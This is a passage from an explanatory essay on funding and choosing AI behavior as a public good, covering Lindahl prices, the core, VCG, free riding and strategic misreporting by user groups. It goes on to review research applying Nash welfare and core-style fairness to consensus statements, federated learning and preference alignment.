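The lie works because only group 1 contributes to A, so the calculation gives group 1 a utility of 0.6 by its reported values. If group 1 reports a lower value for C, the AI has to use more of A to reach 0.6. Group 1 still uses all its influence, but it moves 0.089 of it from the compromise, C, to its favorite, A, so group 2 contributes a larger share of the influence behind C.

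Just above a report of 0.45, group 1's true utility reaches about 0.673, at the other end of the core. Below 0.45, the two groups' reported values for C sum to less than 1, so their prices no longer cover its cost. The compromise fails, and each group's influence goes to its own favorite.

Group 1 doesn't know exactly where the compromise collapses unless it knows group 2's values, but this uncertainty gives it no reason to be honest. It gets 0.6 whether it tells the truth or the compromise collapses, so lying puts only group 2 at risk.

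Group 2 can't gain by lying if group 1 is honest. An honest report guarantees group 1 at least 0.6, and the Lindahl mix is already group 2's best option that meets this guarantee. But group 2 might understate its value for C in self-defense. If it reports 0.46, the AI stops using the compromise, C, whenever group 1 reports less than 0.54. If group 1 reports 0.50 at the same time, the AI uses A in 60% of cases and policy B (the neutral list of arguments) in 40%, although both groups would prefer the honest mix or something close to it.

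### One liar or millions

A single user has little to gain from a false report about a behavior mix. If one of group 1's 600 million members claims that C is worthless, that person's utility rises by about four billionths. But if just 3% of the group, or 18 million people, make the same claim in an organized campaign, the AI uses A in about 20% of cases, the same share as if the whole group had reported 0.50. This happens because Nash welfare gives more weight to people who seem to be getting the least, and these people appear to get nothing from most of what the AI does.

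When people pay in money, even one person can gain a lot from a false report. Suppose Ben reports half of his true value for the health checking. He and Ana then buy eight hours instead of ten, and he pays $6 an hour instead of $10. His net gain rises from $50 to $80, while Ana's falls from $100 to $64. In the population with 100 copies of each person, one Ben who claims to get nothing from the checking saves his whole bill of $1.99, and the group buys about one second less of checking.

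*Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2025) quotes Samuelson's 1954 warning that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". It also examines the *VCG mechanism*, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, which removes that interest by making each person pay for the loss that their presence causes to everyone else. A person's report affects their payment only by changing what the group buys, so it is best for them to report honestly whatever others report.

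Without Ben, Ana would buy five hours and gain $25. With him, the group buys ten hours, which are worth $300 to Ana and cost $300, so the others gain nothing before Ben pays. He therefore pays the $25 they lose. By the same reasoning, Ana pays $150. Each bill is the lowest that person could have in the core. Delacrétaz and colleagues prove more generally that if each person's price can vary freely from one option to another, the VCG payment equals that person's lowest Lindahl price.

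Because everyone pays their lowest price at once, the payments can fall short of the cost. Ana and Ben pay $175 toward a bill of $300, so somebody else has to cover the other $125. Delacrétaz and colleagues show that the payments balance only when there is a single possible set of Lindahl bills. In a large population, the shortfall can be nearly the whole cost. With 100 copies each of Ana and Ben, all 200 people together would pay less than one cent of the $597 bill, because no individual changes the outcome much. A developer willing to fund the checking anyway could still use the mechanism to learn how much to buy.

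Nobody can make such payments with influence that has no other use. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1980 theorem by Aanund Hylland implying that every efficient rule for dividing a budget rewards some false reports, unless it makes one person a dictator. Similar results hold even if people only say which projects they approve of, so a developer can't remove the problem by asking simpler questions.

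### Rules whose equilibria are Lindahl outcomes

A weaker goal is to find rules that lead people to the Lindahl outcome even though they act selfishly. In a *Nash equilibrium*, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Groves and John Ledyard published a rule with efficient Nash equilibria in 1977. Leonid Hurwicz in 1979 and Mark Walker in 1981 designed rules whose Nash equilibria are Lindahl outcomes.

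Walker's rule asks each participant to request an amount, which can be negative, and the group buys the sum of the requests. With three participants, the first one's price is

price per unit = cost per unit / 3 + third participant's request − second participant's request

The other two prices follow the same pattern in a circle. The differences cancel out, so the prices always sum to the cost. A participant's own request changes the total amount but not their price, so each participant does best to adjust the total to the amount they want at that price. When nobody wants to adjust it further, they all want the same amount, which is a Lindahl equilibrium.

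People may never reach equilibrium, though. *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms* (Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker, 2012) tested Walker's rule and two later ones, one by Taesung Kim and one by Yan Chen, with students at the University of Arizona. Nine groups of three used each rule for 40 rounds. Under Kim's and Chen's rules, participants also predict the total and pay for their errors. Under Chen's rule, they pay for other people's errors as well.

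| Last ten rounds | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the public good, out of a possible 243 | 100 | 186 | 189 |
| Participants worse off than with no public good | 28% | 6% | 43% |
| Average budget surplus or deficit | 0 | 43 | 947 |

Requests under Walker's rule did not settle. Under Chen's rule they came closest to equilibrium, but the charges that pushed them there produced surpluses and deficits several times larger than the benefit of the good. Kim's rule did best overall. Taxes did not converge to Lindahl's under any of the three rules. This was so even though participants had a calculator for trying out hypothetical choices and each group had only three members, so the results are not encouraging for a scheme in which millions of people would have to learn how to respond to one another.

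*A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods* (Van Essen and Walker, 2015) proposes a rule that is safer to use before people reach equilibrium. Each participant names a maximum amount and a maximum price per unit. If the prices together cover the cost of a unit, the group buys the smallest amount named and splits any excess equally as a discount. Otherwise it buys nothing. Nobody pays more than they offered, so people who offer only terms they would accept can't end up worse off than with no public good.

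Ana and Ben reach the Lindahl outcome under this rule if both name ten hours, Ana offers $20 and Ben offers $10. But the rule has many other equilibria. If Ben insists on paying no more than $6, Ana's best reply is to offer $24 and name eight hours, which gives Ben exactly what he got by halving his reported value. The Lindahl outcome is the only efficient equilibrium, but the rule doesn't force people to choose it. Any participant can also veto the purchase by naming zero hours. That might be acceptable for a few organizations that share a model, but among a billion users, somebody would almost certainly use the veto.

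### What the Nash rule rewards

Brandl and colleagues ask whether people would want to contribute, leaving false reports aside. In their model, each person has some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The Nash rule then divides the pool to maximize Nash welfare, weighting each person by their contribution.

Under the rule, an extra dollar from one person provably always raises that person's utility by at least as much as a dollar spent on the project they value least among those they value above zero. If people only approve or disapprove of projects, each extra dollar therefore adds at least a dollar to the projects the contributor approves of. It can add more, because the rule may also redirect other people's money toward those projects.

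The guarantee is weaker when people care much more about some projects than others. Suppose three people have $1 each. A shared project is worth 1 per dollar to each person, and each also has a private favorite worth 1.8 per dollar to them and nothing to the others. If they all contribute, the Nash rule puts $3 into the shared project, and everyone gets 3. If one stays out, the other two still put $2 into it. The person who stayed out gets 2 from the shared project and 1.8 from spending their own dollar on their favorite, for a total of 3.8.

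No efficient rule can prevent this in general. Brandl and colleagues prove it with the same kind of example:

1. An efficient rule never funds two private favorites at once, because everyone would prefer to move that money to the shared project. So at least one person's favorite gets nothing. Call that person the third.
2. If only the other two contributed, the rule would again leave out one favorite. For that contributor to do as well as by spending a dollar alone, at least $1.80 would have to go to the shared project.
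3. The third person would enjoy that 1.8 without paying. To make up for the dollar they could have spent on their favorite, joining would have to give them at least 3.6. But a pool of $3 that doesn't fund their favorite can give them no more than 3.

### Staying out altogether

The same temptation exists with a single public good. Take three of the identical taxpayers from earlier, each with an income of 1 and a utility of x × G (private consumption times the public good). In the Lindahl equilibrium, each pays 1/2, so G is 1.5 and everyone's utility is 0.75. If one of them stays out and the other two still pay 1/2 each, G falls to 1. The one who stays out keeps the full income of 1 and gets a utility of 1.

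Foley's core misses this, because under his rule a person who leaves loses the others' public good and gets only 0.25.

The problem gets worse with more people. If m people take part, each of them gets m/4, and someone who drops out gets (m − 1)/2, so a person does better by dropping out whenever more than two people take part. In a population of 1,000, no more than two would stay, and they would provide one unit of the public good, while the efficient amount is 500.

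Rules that lead people to Lindahl outcomes don't solve this problem, because they assume everyone takes part. Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, prove that no such rule always gives everyone a reason to join. In one example, two people with incomes of 10 and 20 would together provide 11 units of the public good. If the poorer one stays out, the richer one provides 6, and if the richer one stays out, the poorer one provides 5. Each prefers to stay out if the other takes part. For the kinds of preferences they study, cases in which everyone would join become rarer as the population grows, and eventually disappear.

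Konishi and Shinohara (2010), in *Voluntary Participation and Provision of Public Goods in Large Finite Economies*, extend the result to many other rules. They divide each person into smaller and smaller copies, so that the efficient amount of the public good stays the same while each copy values it less. If losing a small fraction of the participants only slightly reduces the amount provided, the amount people provide in equilibrium falls to zero as the population grows.

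This is because people stay only if they would lose at least as much by leaving as they pay in fees. The fees have to cover the cost of the good, so the participants' losses from leaving must add up to at least that cost. If each person is replaced by a million copies who each value the good a millionth as much, one copy's departure hardly changes the amount provided. Even a million such losses add up to almost nothing. The result applies to Lindahl's rule, fixed fees and the VCG mechanism.

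Under some rules, a few departures can make a big difference. A developer could announce that it will pay for health checking only if 95% of users sign up. If exactly 95% did, each of them would know that leaving would end the checking. But users have to believe the threat, and the developer would be tempted to go ahead with 94%. Too few people might also sign up, since one more signature makes no difference when the total is far below the threshold.

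*Contributing or free-riding?* (Furusawa and Konishi, 2011) instead builds free riding into the definition of stability. Its "free-riding-proof core" determines who contributes, how much they provide and how they share the cost. Such an outcome always exists, but it is usually inefficient. The free-riding-proof core would give a developer a more realistic prediction of voluntary funding than Foley's core does, but it would not be a better target.

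### Who could lose from a Lindahl arrangement

People who don't coordinate may still contribute something, as Ana would by buying five hours on her own. Someone who benefits from such contributions can lose by moving to Lindahl's prices. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) compare the two arrangements in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, using a model where each person chooses a contribution given what everyone else contributes.

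Suppose two people with utility x × G have incomes of 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Richer person pays | Poorer person pays | Public good | Richer person's utility | Poorer person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated giving | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Lindahl equilibrium | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Without coordination, the richer person pays four fifths of the cost and ends up no better off than the poorer one. Under Lindahl's prices, the two people get more of the public good, but the poorer person's bill triples, leaving them worse off than without coordination. In this example, both gain only if each has more than 4/9 of the total income.

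More generally, Buchholz and colleagues show that anyone who contributes without coordination gains from the change if their share of the cost doesn't rise. If it does rise, the result depends on whether the extra public good makes up for it. Larger populations help because uncoordinated giving falls further short of the efficient amount as the population grows. With enough copies of everyone, all of them gain, and in this example three copies are enough. But this assumes that the distribution of income stays the same. For a population of any size, some income distribution is so unequal that only one person gains.

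AI companies currently pay for most of the testing and checking that benefits their free users. If a developer charged those users Lindahl prices, they would have to pay more than the almost nothing they pay now. Some could end up worse off even if the AI improved, so the developer shouldn't assume that they would agree to an efficient plan. It could compensate them or use an arrangement without payments.

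### Influence that nobody can keep

Groups lose the usual reason to hold back when they don't contribute money. If a developer assigns influence shares that people can't sell or spend elsewhere, a group that withholds influence only reduces its own say. If group 2 used only half of its 0.4 share, its utility would fall from 0.489 to 0.306. If it used none, the AI would always follow policy A, and group 2 would get nothing.

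Italy has a somewhat similar scheme for taxes. Brandl and colleagues describe how taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a nonprofit of their choice. They pay the tax either way, so they save nothing by not choosing. More than 10 million people took part in 2017.

This is a good answer to people who would withhold their influence, but it has three gaps. One is that fixed shares do not prevent false reports like group 1's, which was itself a kind of free riding because it left more of the burden of the compromise to group 2.

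Influence also has an outside use if the developer lets groups take their shares out of the joint calculation and spend them directly on a favorite behavior. A group could then gain by staying out, like the person who got 3.8 by staying out of the pool. The developer should therefore put all the issues into one calculation and not let anyone withdraw their share.

A group can still be worse off in the Lindahl mix than without coordination. Suppose groups 1 and 2 each hold 0.4 of the influence and value policy C at 0.9. A third group holds 0.2, likes A and B equally, and gets nothing from C. If each group puts its influence behind its favorite policy, the AI never uses C, and the third group gets 1 because the other two failed to compromise. In the Lindahl mix, the AI uses C in 55% of cases, and the third group gets 0.45. The third group would probably oppose the change, though it has little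 ground for complaint, since 0.45 is more than twice what its own share could secure.

Fixed shares also don't raise any money. They can determine how often the AI follows each policy or which answers the experts check, but someone still has to pay the experts.

### Restricting access

A developer can raise that money by charging for access, as OpenAI does for its better models. If the three taxpayers could exclude anyone who didn't pay, a person who left would get 0.25 instead of 1, so all three would stay.

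Excluding someone who would benefit from a public good is wasteful when serving one more user costs almost nothing. *Public Provision of a Private Good as a Constrained Efficient Outcome* (2016) nevertheless finds that, in its model, the best scheme for an excludable public good always includes a positive access fee. The revenue helps pay for a good that people would otherwise provide too little of.

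The fee works only to the extent that people who don't pay lose the benefit. Suppose the developer can withhold only part of the public good from people who leave. To make everyone stay, it has to withhold just over a quarter of the benefit when there are three taxpayers and about half when there are 1,000. Open-weight models make this harder, because someone who loses access can switch to a model that is only a few months behind.

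Half may be achievable for health answers, since most of the benefit probably goes to the people who ask the questions. It is much less likely for a rule against helping with bombs, which protects people who have never used the AI. It is also much less likely for political posts, because group 2 would still read what the AI writes for group 1 even if the developer closed every account in group 2.

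A developer could combine the two approaches by treating revenue from access as a fixed budget and assigning people shares of influence over how to divide it. Non-users could hold shares too, so the tenant who receives an AI-written legal threat would have a say in how the developer spends the money. But the size of the budget would depend on what users will pay for their own access. That price leaves out most of the benefit to the tenant, so the developer would probably spend too little on behaviors that mainly protect other people.

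## Trials of the method in language models and jointly trained models

Fixed shares of influence remove the reason to hold money back, but a developer still has to make a working model follow them. Researchers have begun to do this for text that a language model writes on behalf of a group, and for models that several organizations train together. Many of their methods maximize a product like Nash welfare or apply some version of the core test. Few involve payments, and most trials have used simulated participants.

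### A lottery over possible statements

Suppose the members of a group disagree about an issue and ask a language model to write one statement for all of them. The statement is a public good for the group because everyone gets the same text. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, calculate how often the model should write each possible statement. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard way to describe a series of choices.)

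Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each choice of token is a branching point in a tree, and each complete path through the tree is a statement. The method has five steps:

1. Each participant writes down an opinion, and the developer prompts a language model with it. This gives every participant a personalized model.
2. Another model proposes a few tokens at each branching point, which fixes the set of possible statements.
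3. The value of a statement to a participant is the probability that their personalized model would write it.
4. A computer finds the lottery over complete statements that maximizes Nash welfare.
5. The developer converts the lottery into a probability for each token:

probability of a token = total probability of the statements that continue with it / total probability of the statements that share the text so far

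Suppose three people are discussing phones in schools. The first likes only the statement "Ban phones completely", the second only "Ban phones in class", and the third only "Allow phones". The lottery gives each statement a probability of one third. The model therefore starts with "Ban" two thirds of the time, and after "Ban phones" it is equally likely to continue with "completely" or "in class". Choosing tokens with these probabilities reproduces the lottery exactly.

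Participants contribute their opinions and an equal share of the influence, but they pay nothing, and prices are only implied. No statement has an upper limit, so the Nash lottery is a Lindahl equilibrium, as Kroer and Peters explain, and is therefore also in the core. The usual formula gives each person's price for each statement.

Blair and Larson checked this on a small tree with four steps and three options at each, which makes 81 possible statements. The participants were random vectors, and one setting controlled how polarized they were. For each coalition, a linear program found the largest factor by which all the members could improve their utilities using only their own share of the probability.

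No coalition could gain under the Nash lottery, however polarized the participants were. The proof already guaranteed this result, so the test is more informative about the two alternatives. A uniform lottery, which makes every statement equally likely, became steadily easier to block as polarization rose. Always choosing the statement with the highest total value also became steadily easier to block, and ended up highly blockable.

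Both rules fail because they can give a participant less than their own share of the probability would. If one of ten participants cares about only one of 81 statements, a uniform lottery gives them 1/81 of that statement's value. Putting their tenth of the probability on it would give them 1/10, about eight times as much. Always choosing the statement with the highest total value can leave them with almost nothing.

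### Limits of the statement lottery

The number of statements grows exponentially with their length. With only two options per token, there are more than a quadrillion possible 50-token statements. Blair and Larson suggest grouping tokens so that the model chooses a whole block at a time. With blocks of ten tokens and two options per block, only 32 statements remain.

But grouping can remove the best statement, and there is no limit to how far this can lower Nash welfare. Suppose two people both value one statement at 0.9 and another at 0.01, and grouping keeps only the second. Nash welfare, taken here as the product of their values, falls from 0.81 to 0.0001. The outcome still passes the core test, because no coalition can propose a statement that isn't on the list. Whoever draws up the list therefore has a lot of power, as with the filter in the security example.

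The values are also rough. Blair and Larson tested whether a model's probabilities track what people think, using data from 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with each person's opinion and compared its probabilities for the statements with that person's ratings. The correlation rose as the model received more of the opinion, but it was still "somewhat low" when the model received the whole opinion.

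Some of the error probably comes from using probability as a measure of value. Each extra token multiplies a statement's probability by a number no greater than 1, so long statements tend to score lower than short ones. The test on the 42 people corrected for length, but the values in the lottery are not corrected. A personalized model that spreads its probability evenly also makes its participant look indifferent, so they have no effect on which outcome maximizes Nash welfare, even if they care a great deal and the model has failed to learn what they want. There is also nothing to stop a participant from writing a more extreme opinion than the one they hold.

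The core guarantee applies to the lottery, not to the statement the model eventually writes. In the example of phones in schools, two of the three people get nothing from whichever statement is drawn.

When a group needs just one statement, Blair and Larson drop Nash welfare and look for the statement that is best for the worst-served participant. They don't prove any guarantee for this approach. One of their methods, beam search, keeps a few promising drafts and extends them token by token. They scored each statement by its perplexity under the worst-served participant's personalized model, where lower perplexity means the statement is more likely. On three issues from an earlier study of people's written opinions, beam search averaged 2.87, while picking the best of four ordinary samples averaged 6.35.

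That comparison favors beam search because the same model guided the search and scored the results. In a further test, a different model, Gemma 2 9B, wrote the statements. When Llama scored them, beam search averaged 10.16, worse than the 7.67 from picking the best of five samples. The people whose opinions went into these tests did not rate the new statements. Blair and Larson recommend treating the output as material for discussion, not a binding decision, until researchers understand the methods better.

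### Models that several organizations train together

In *federated learning*, several participants train one model without pooling their raw data. Hospitals, for example, might do this to keep patient records private. In each round, every participant improves the current model on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which combines them. They all share the final model, but it may work much better for some than for others.

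Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, applied the core to this setting. They define a participant's utility as a constant minus the model's average error on that participant's data, and they use the rule that scales a coalition's utility by its size. Their method, CoreFed, maximizes the product of the utilities. In practice, the server weights each participant's changes by

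1 / participant's current utility

so participants whom the model serves badly count for more. These are the same weights that the Lindahl solution implies for an AI's objective when everyone has an equal share. The participants contribute what they learn from their data, and they neither pay nor receive money.

The standard method, FedAvg, averages the changes. In one test, three simulated participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures.

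| Method | Utility of participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.25 | 3.25 | 3.46 |
| CoreFed | 1.63 | 3.17 | 3.32 |

Participant 1 alone could block the FedAvg model, because a third of 1.63 is 0.54, more than twice what it gets. The other two give up very little under CoreFed. In this and similar tests with up to ten participants, Chaudhury and colleagues checked that no coalition would gain by switching from the CoreFed model to the FedAvg one. This doesn't establish that the CoreFed model is in the core, which would require comparing it with every possible model.

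The constant in the utility formula again determines what counts as zero utility. It must be larger than the worst possible error, but can otherwise take any value. If errors range from 0 to 3 and the constant is 100, every utility is between 97 and 100. The weights are then almost equal, so CoreFed does nearly the same thing as minimizing the average error. The core test also becomes almost meaningless, because even a third of the best possible utility is far below what everyone already has.

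A weighted version of CoreFed allows unequal influence. Chaudhury and colleagues suggest the amount of data as one possible weight, so a participant with 60% of the data would be guaranteed at least 60% of its best possible utility. Data would give participants influence, much as money does in Lindahl's original scheme. This seems reasonable among companies, but less so if some groups have little data because nobody collected it.

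Federated learning is unusual because a coalition can leave and train its own model. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021) therefore compares the errors that participants would get by staying or leaving. It proves, in a simple statistical model, that no group would prefer to leave if nobody has more examples than the variance of the noise in the data divided by the variance between participants. If those variances are 10 and 0.1, the limit is 100 examples each. Participants with little data need one another's examples, but those with plenty may do better training only with similar participants.

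### When one model has to serve everyone

CoreFed's guarantee holds when utilities are concave, which roughly means that each participant values a blend of two models at least as much as it values the two on average. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition, but neural networks generally don't. For neural networks, Chaudhury and colleagues prove only that no nearby model would be much better for any coalition.

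*Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* (Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues, 2024) shows that no method can do much better with utilities. In its example, the possible models lie on a line from 0 to 1. One participant gets a utility of 1 at the left end and the other gets 1 at the right end. Each participant's utility is zero beyond a short distance from their own end, so any single model leaves at least one of them with zero.

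A behavior mix avoids this problem. If a developer could keep both models and use each for half the requests, each participant would get half their best utility. Averaging the two models' parameters would instead give a model in the middle of the line, which is worthless to both participants. So a developer who wants the protection of a Lindahl mix should combine the models' behavior and not assume that combining their parameters has the same effect.

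For a single model, Chaudhury and colleagues replace utilities with ranks. Under their *proportional veto core*, a coalition of 70% of the participants can veto 70% of the models, so if its members all have the same preferences, the chosen model must be in their top 30%. Chaudhury and colleagues prove that a model in this core exists under very mild assumptions, which neural networks meet. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) uses the same kind of veto to combine the policies of several agents.

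A guarantee about ranks can also protect a large majority better than a guarantee about utility. In another of their examples, 99 of 100 participants agree and one has almost opposite preferences. Guaranteeing every participant a hundredth of their best possible utility leaves all 100 with about that much. The veto rule gives the 99 about 99% of their best possible utility but leaves the one who disagrees worse off.

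Ranks are limited because they depend on which models are on the list. Most settings of a neural network's parameters are useless, so a model can be in the top 30% of all possible models and still be bad. The training method instead starts from a promising model, collects a representative set of models around it, and applies the veto to that set. Ranks within this set are more meaningful, but whoever chooses the set has the same power as someone who groups tokens. In tests with about 100 participants, the method had similar total utility to FedAvg and CoreFed, with significantly fairer results.

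Participants can also split into coalitions. In *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2026), each coalition trains its own model, and a coordinator that earns money from the models makes real payments to participants for joining. These payments compensate for the costs and benefits of working together instead of covering each participant's share of a common bill.

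Hasan also uses a different stability test from the core, checking only whether any single participant would rather move to another coalition or work alone. In simulations on CIFAR-10, dividing each coalition's surplus equally left no stable arrangement in three of five runs. Payments based on how well each pair of participants worked together led to a stable arrangement in all five, and that arrangement had the highest estimated total surplus. This approach suits participants who need different models, but it means they don't all share one. It wouldn't help with political posts, where each group also has to read what the other group's model writes.

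### A share of the decisions

People may want both a good result from an AI and a say in what it does. In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) study a system that repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which gives every participant a reward. They define a participant's *decision share* as the fraction of the time the system chooses one of that participant's favorite options.

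Maximizing Nash welfare can leave someone with no decision share at all. Caiata and colleagues give this example:

| | Value of option 1 | Value of option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Participant 2 | 0 | 1 |

The Nash solution always chooses option 2, which gives participant 1 a utility of 0.99 and participant 2 a utility of 1, so it never chooses option 1, participant 1's favorite. The *procedural core* applies the core test to decision shares instead of utilities. Under this test, participant 1 can block the outcome, because half of the influence would secure option 1 half of the time.

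Maximizing the product of decision shares always gives an outcome in the procedural core. Here, that outcome uses each option half the time, which raises participant 1's utility by 0.005 and lowers participant 2's by 0.5.

This calculation is the usual Lindahl one, except that each participant's favorites count as 1 and everything else counts as 0. It therefore also implies prices. Each participant puts an equal share of the probability into their favorites and never contributes to a compromise.

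For the political posts, each group's influence would go to its own favorite, so the AI would never use the compromise, C, even if everyone were honest. Both groups would prefer some mixes that include C. The rule's one advantage is that group 1 can no longer gain by understating what C is worth to it, because the value of C doesn't count.

Caiata and colleagues accept such losses and argue that a good second choice can't replace a say in the decision. They compare two children in a car, one of whom always gets the second-best seat while the other alternates between the best seat, in front, and the worst. Both may be equally satisfied on average, but only the second child ever gets to sit in front. They also cite a case from psychology research in which a woman left court angry after a judge dismissed her traffic ticket without hearing her argument.

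The court case is weaker support than it seems, because the woman wanted the judge to listen to her, and a developer can listen to a group without having the AI follow that group's favorite policy a fixed fraction of the time. If both groups have been heard and both prefer the compromise, it is hard to see who benefits when the AI does not use it.

The conflict may often be small in practice. Across 7,776 computer-generated cases, maximizing the product of decision shares achieved an average of 97% of the highest possible total utility. The ordinary Nash solution scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure of how fully it gave participants equal shares of the decision. Caiata and colleagues also tested both methods on rankings of four options by 50 real people from Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Maximizing the product of decision shares achieved 90% of the highest total utility in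 that test, and the Nash solution achieved 99%. The researchers assigned the values themselves, giving 0.9 to each person's first choice, 0.63 to the second, 0.37 to the third and 0.1 to the last, so the test doesn't show how much those people cared about a compromise.

### Inferring shares from comparisons

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, the basic version of RLHF can train the model to give the first answer every time.

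Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for *population-proportional alignment*, in which each option's probability reflects how many people like it best. Participants only compare options, without saying which group they belong to or how much they value anything, and the method uses no prices.

Comparisons between pairs set an upper limit on how many people have each option as their favorite, though they don't give the exact number. If 60% of people prefer some rival to an option, at most 40% can have that option as their favorite. The method finds the lowest such limit for each option and sets the options' probabilities in proportion to these limits.

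For the political posts, suppose that group 1 is 60% of the population and group 2 is 40%. Both groups rank C second.

| Policy | Strongest rival | Highest possible share of first choices | Resulting fraction of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or C | 0.6 | 0.429 |
| B | A or C | 0.4 | 0.286 |
| C | A | 0.4 | 0.286 |

This mix is worth 0.586 to group 1 and 0.443 to group 2. It is not in the core, because group 1 could get 0.6 by itself. It is also inefficient, since the AI uses both A and B when more of C would help both groups. The AI uses each group's favorite in about 71% of the cases that the group's share of the population would justify.

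Pairwise comparisons leave out information, which makes some loss unavoidable. Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no method based only on such comparisons can always give every favorite more than 2/M of its proportional share, or a tenth when there are 20 options. A developer who wants to use Lindahl's method therefore needs to collect more than comparisons.

Their method limits what a group can gain by lying about its ranking, while ordinary RLHF has no such limit. If a group is a fraction w of the population, false answers can't raise its favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2. In the worst case, a group of 10% could still raise its favorite's probability to 55%.

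One trial of the method used rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people. The method gave every movie at least 49% of its proportional share, and its result beat a randomly chosen movie in 60% of comparisons. RLHF won 78% but gave some people's favorites no chance. A setting in the method lets a developer choose a point between these two outcomes.

Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on the color preferences of 1,000 simulated people. Their method gave each color at least 9% of its proportional share, while a standard training method gave at least one color almost none. In two further tests, GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons. The lowest fraction of a proportional share rose from 38% to 50% for answers in different styles, but only from 13% to 14% for answers aimed at different levels of expertise.

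### Whose preferences the training data describe

All these methods depend on accurate information about people's preferences, which is expensive to collect. A developer can ask people directly about some answers and use an AI to predict what they would say about the rest. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others, so the developer has to decide whom to ask more often.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of dividing a budget. Each person's utility is the accuracy of the training data about them, and the method repeatedly selects the question that would most increase a weighted measure of everyone's utility. One version uses the weighted logarithm behind Nash welfare. The main tests instead compared a plain average with a measure that strongly favors the people the data describe least accurately and gives double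 weight to a chosen group.

The training tests examined how well models predicted the preferences of simulated characters, who stood in for people. With the second measure, the characters' real answers to 20% of the questions closed 75% to 86% of the gap between a model trained only on AI predictions and one trained only on real answers. A separate test of which questions to ask also used OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions.

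Money spent asking one person a question can't be spent asking someone else, so asking questions is not a public good. But the answers affect the model that everyone shares. If the developer rarely asks one group and predicts its preferences badly, even a correctly computed Lindahl mix will serve that group badly, whatever its official share of influence.

### Charging for influence

The methods differ more in what participants contribute than in whether they pay.

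| Work | What participants contribute | Prices | Whose preferences or data the tests used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and Larson | Written opinions and equal influence | Implied | Simulated participants, and opinions from earlier studies |
| Chaudhury and colleagues, 2022 | Model changes based on their own data | None | 3 to 10 simulated participants |
| Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024 | Model changes based on their own data | None | About 100 simulated participants |
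| Hasan | Model changes based on their own data | A coordinator pays participants | Simulated participants |
| Caiata and colleagues | Equal shares of the decision | Implied | Simulated participants, and rankings by 50 people |
| Kim and colleagues | Choices between pairs of options | None | Rankings by 1,297 people, simulated people and GPT-4.1 |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers about their preferences | None | Simulated characters and survey data |

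None of these tests had a real group decide whether to accept an outcome or leave. They show that computers can do the calculations on small problems, but they provide little evidence about whether people would consider the results fair.

Auctions for a language model's output do charge participants, who pay directly for influence over the text. Blair and Larson describe two designs from 2024. In one, by Paul Duetting and colleagues, bids change the probabilities with which the model chooses each token. In the other, by Avinava Dubey and colleagues, advertisers bid for prominence in a summary that the model writes.

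Lindahl's original scheme also gives rich people more say, but everyone who benefits from the public good is supposed to pay toward it. In an auction, the text's readers may not bid. Suppose an airline and a hotel bid for space in a summary of ways to spend a weekend. A reader who would prefer a cheap train trip has no bid, so their loss affects neither the text nor the price unless the designer adds a rule to protect readers.

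An auction is reasonable for advertising, where bidders mostly want sales and the platform has its own reasons to keep readers happy. It would be a poor way to choose the policy on political posts. If group 1 had more money, it could buy more of policy A, and group 2 would have to either outbid it or read the posts that policy produced.
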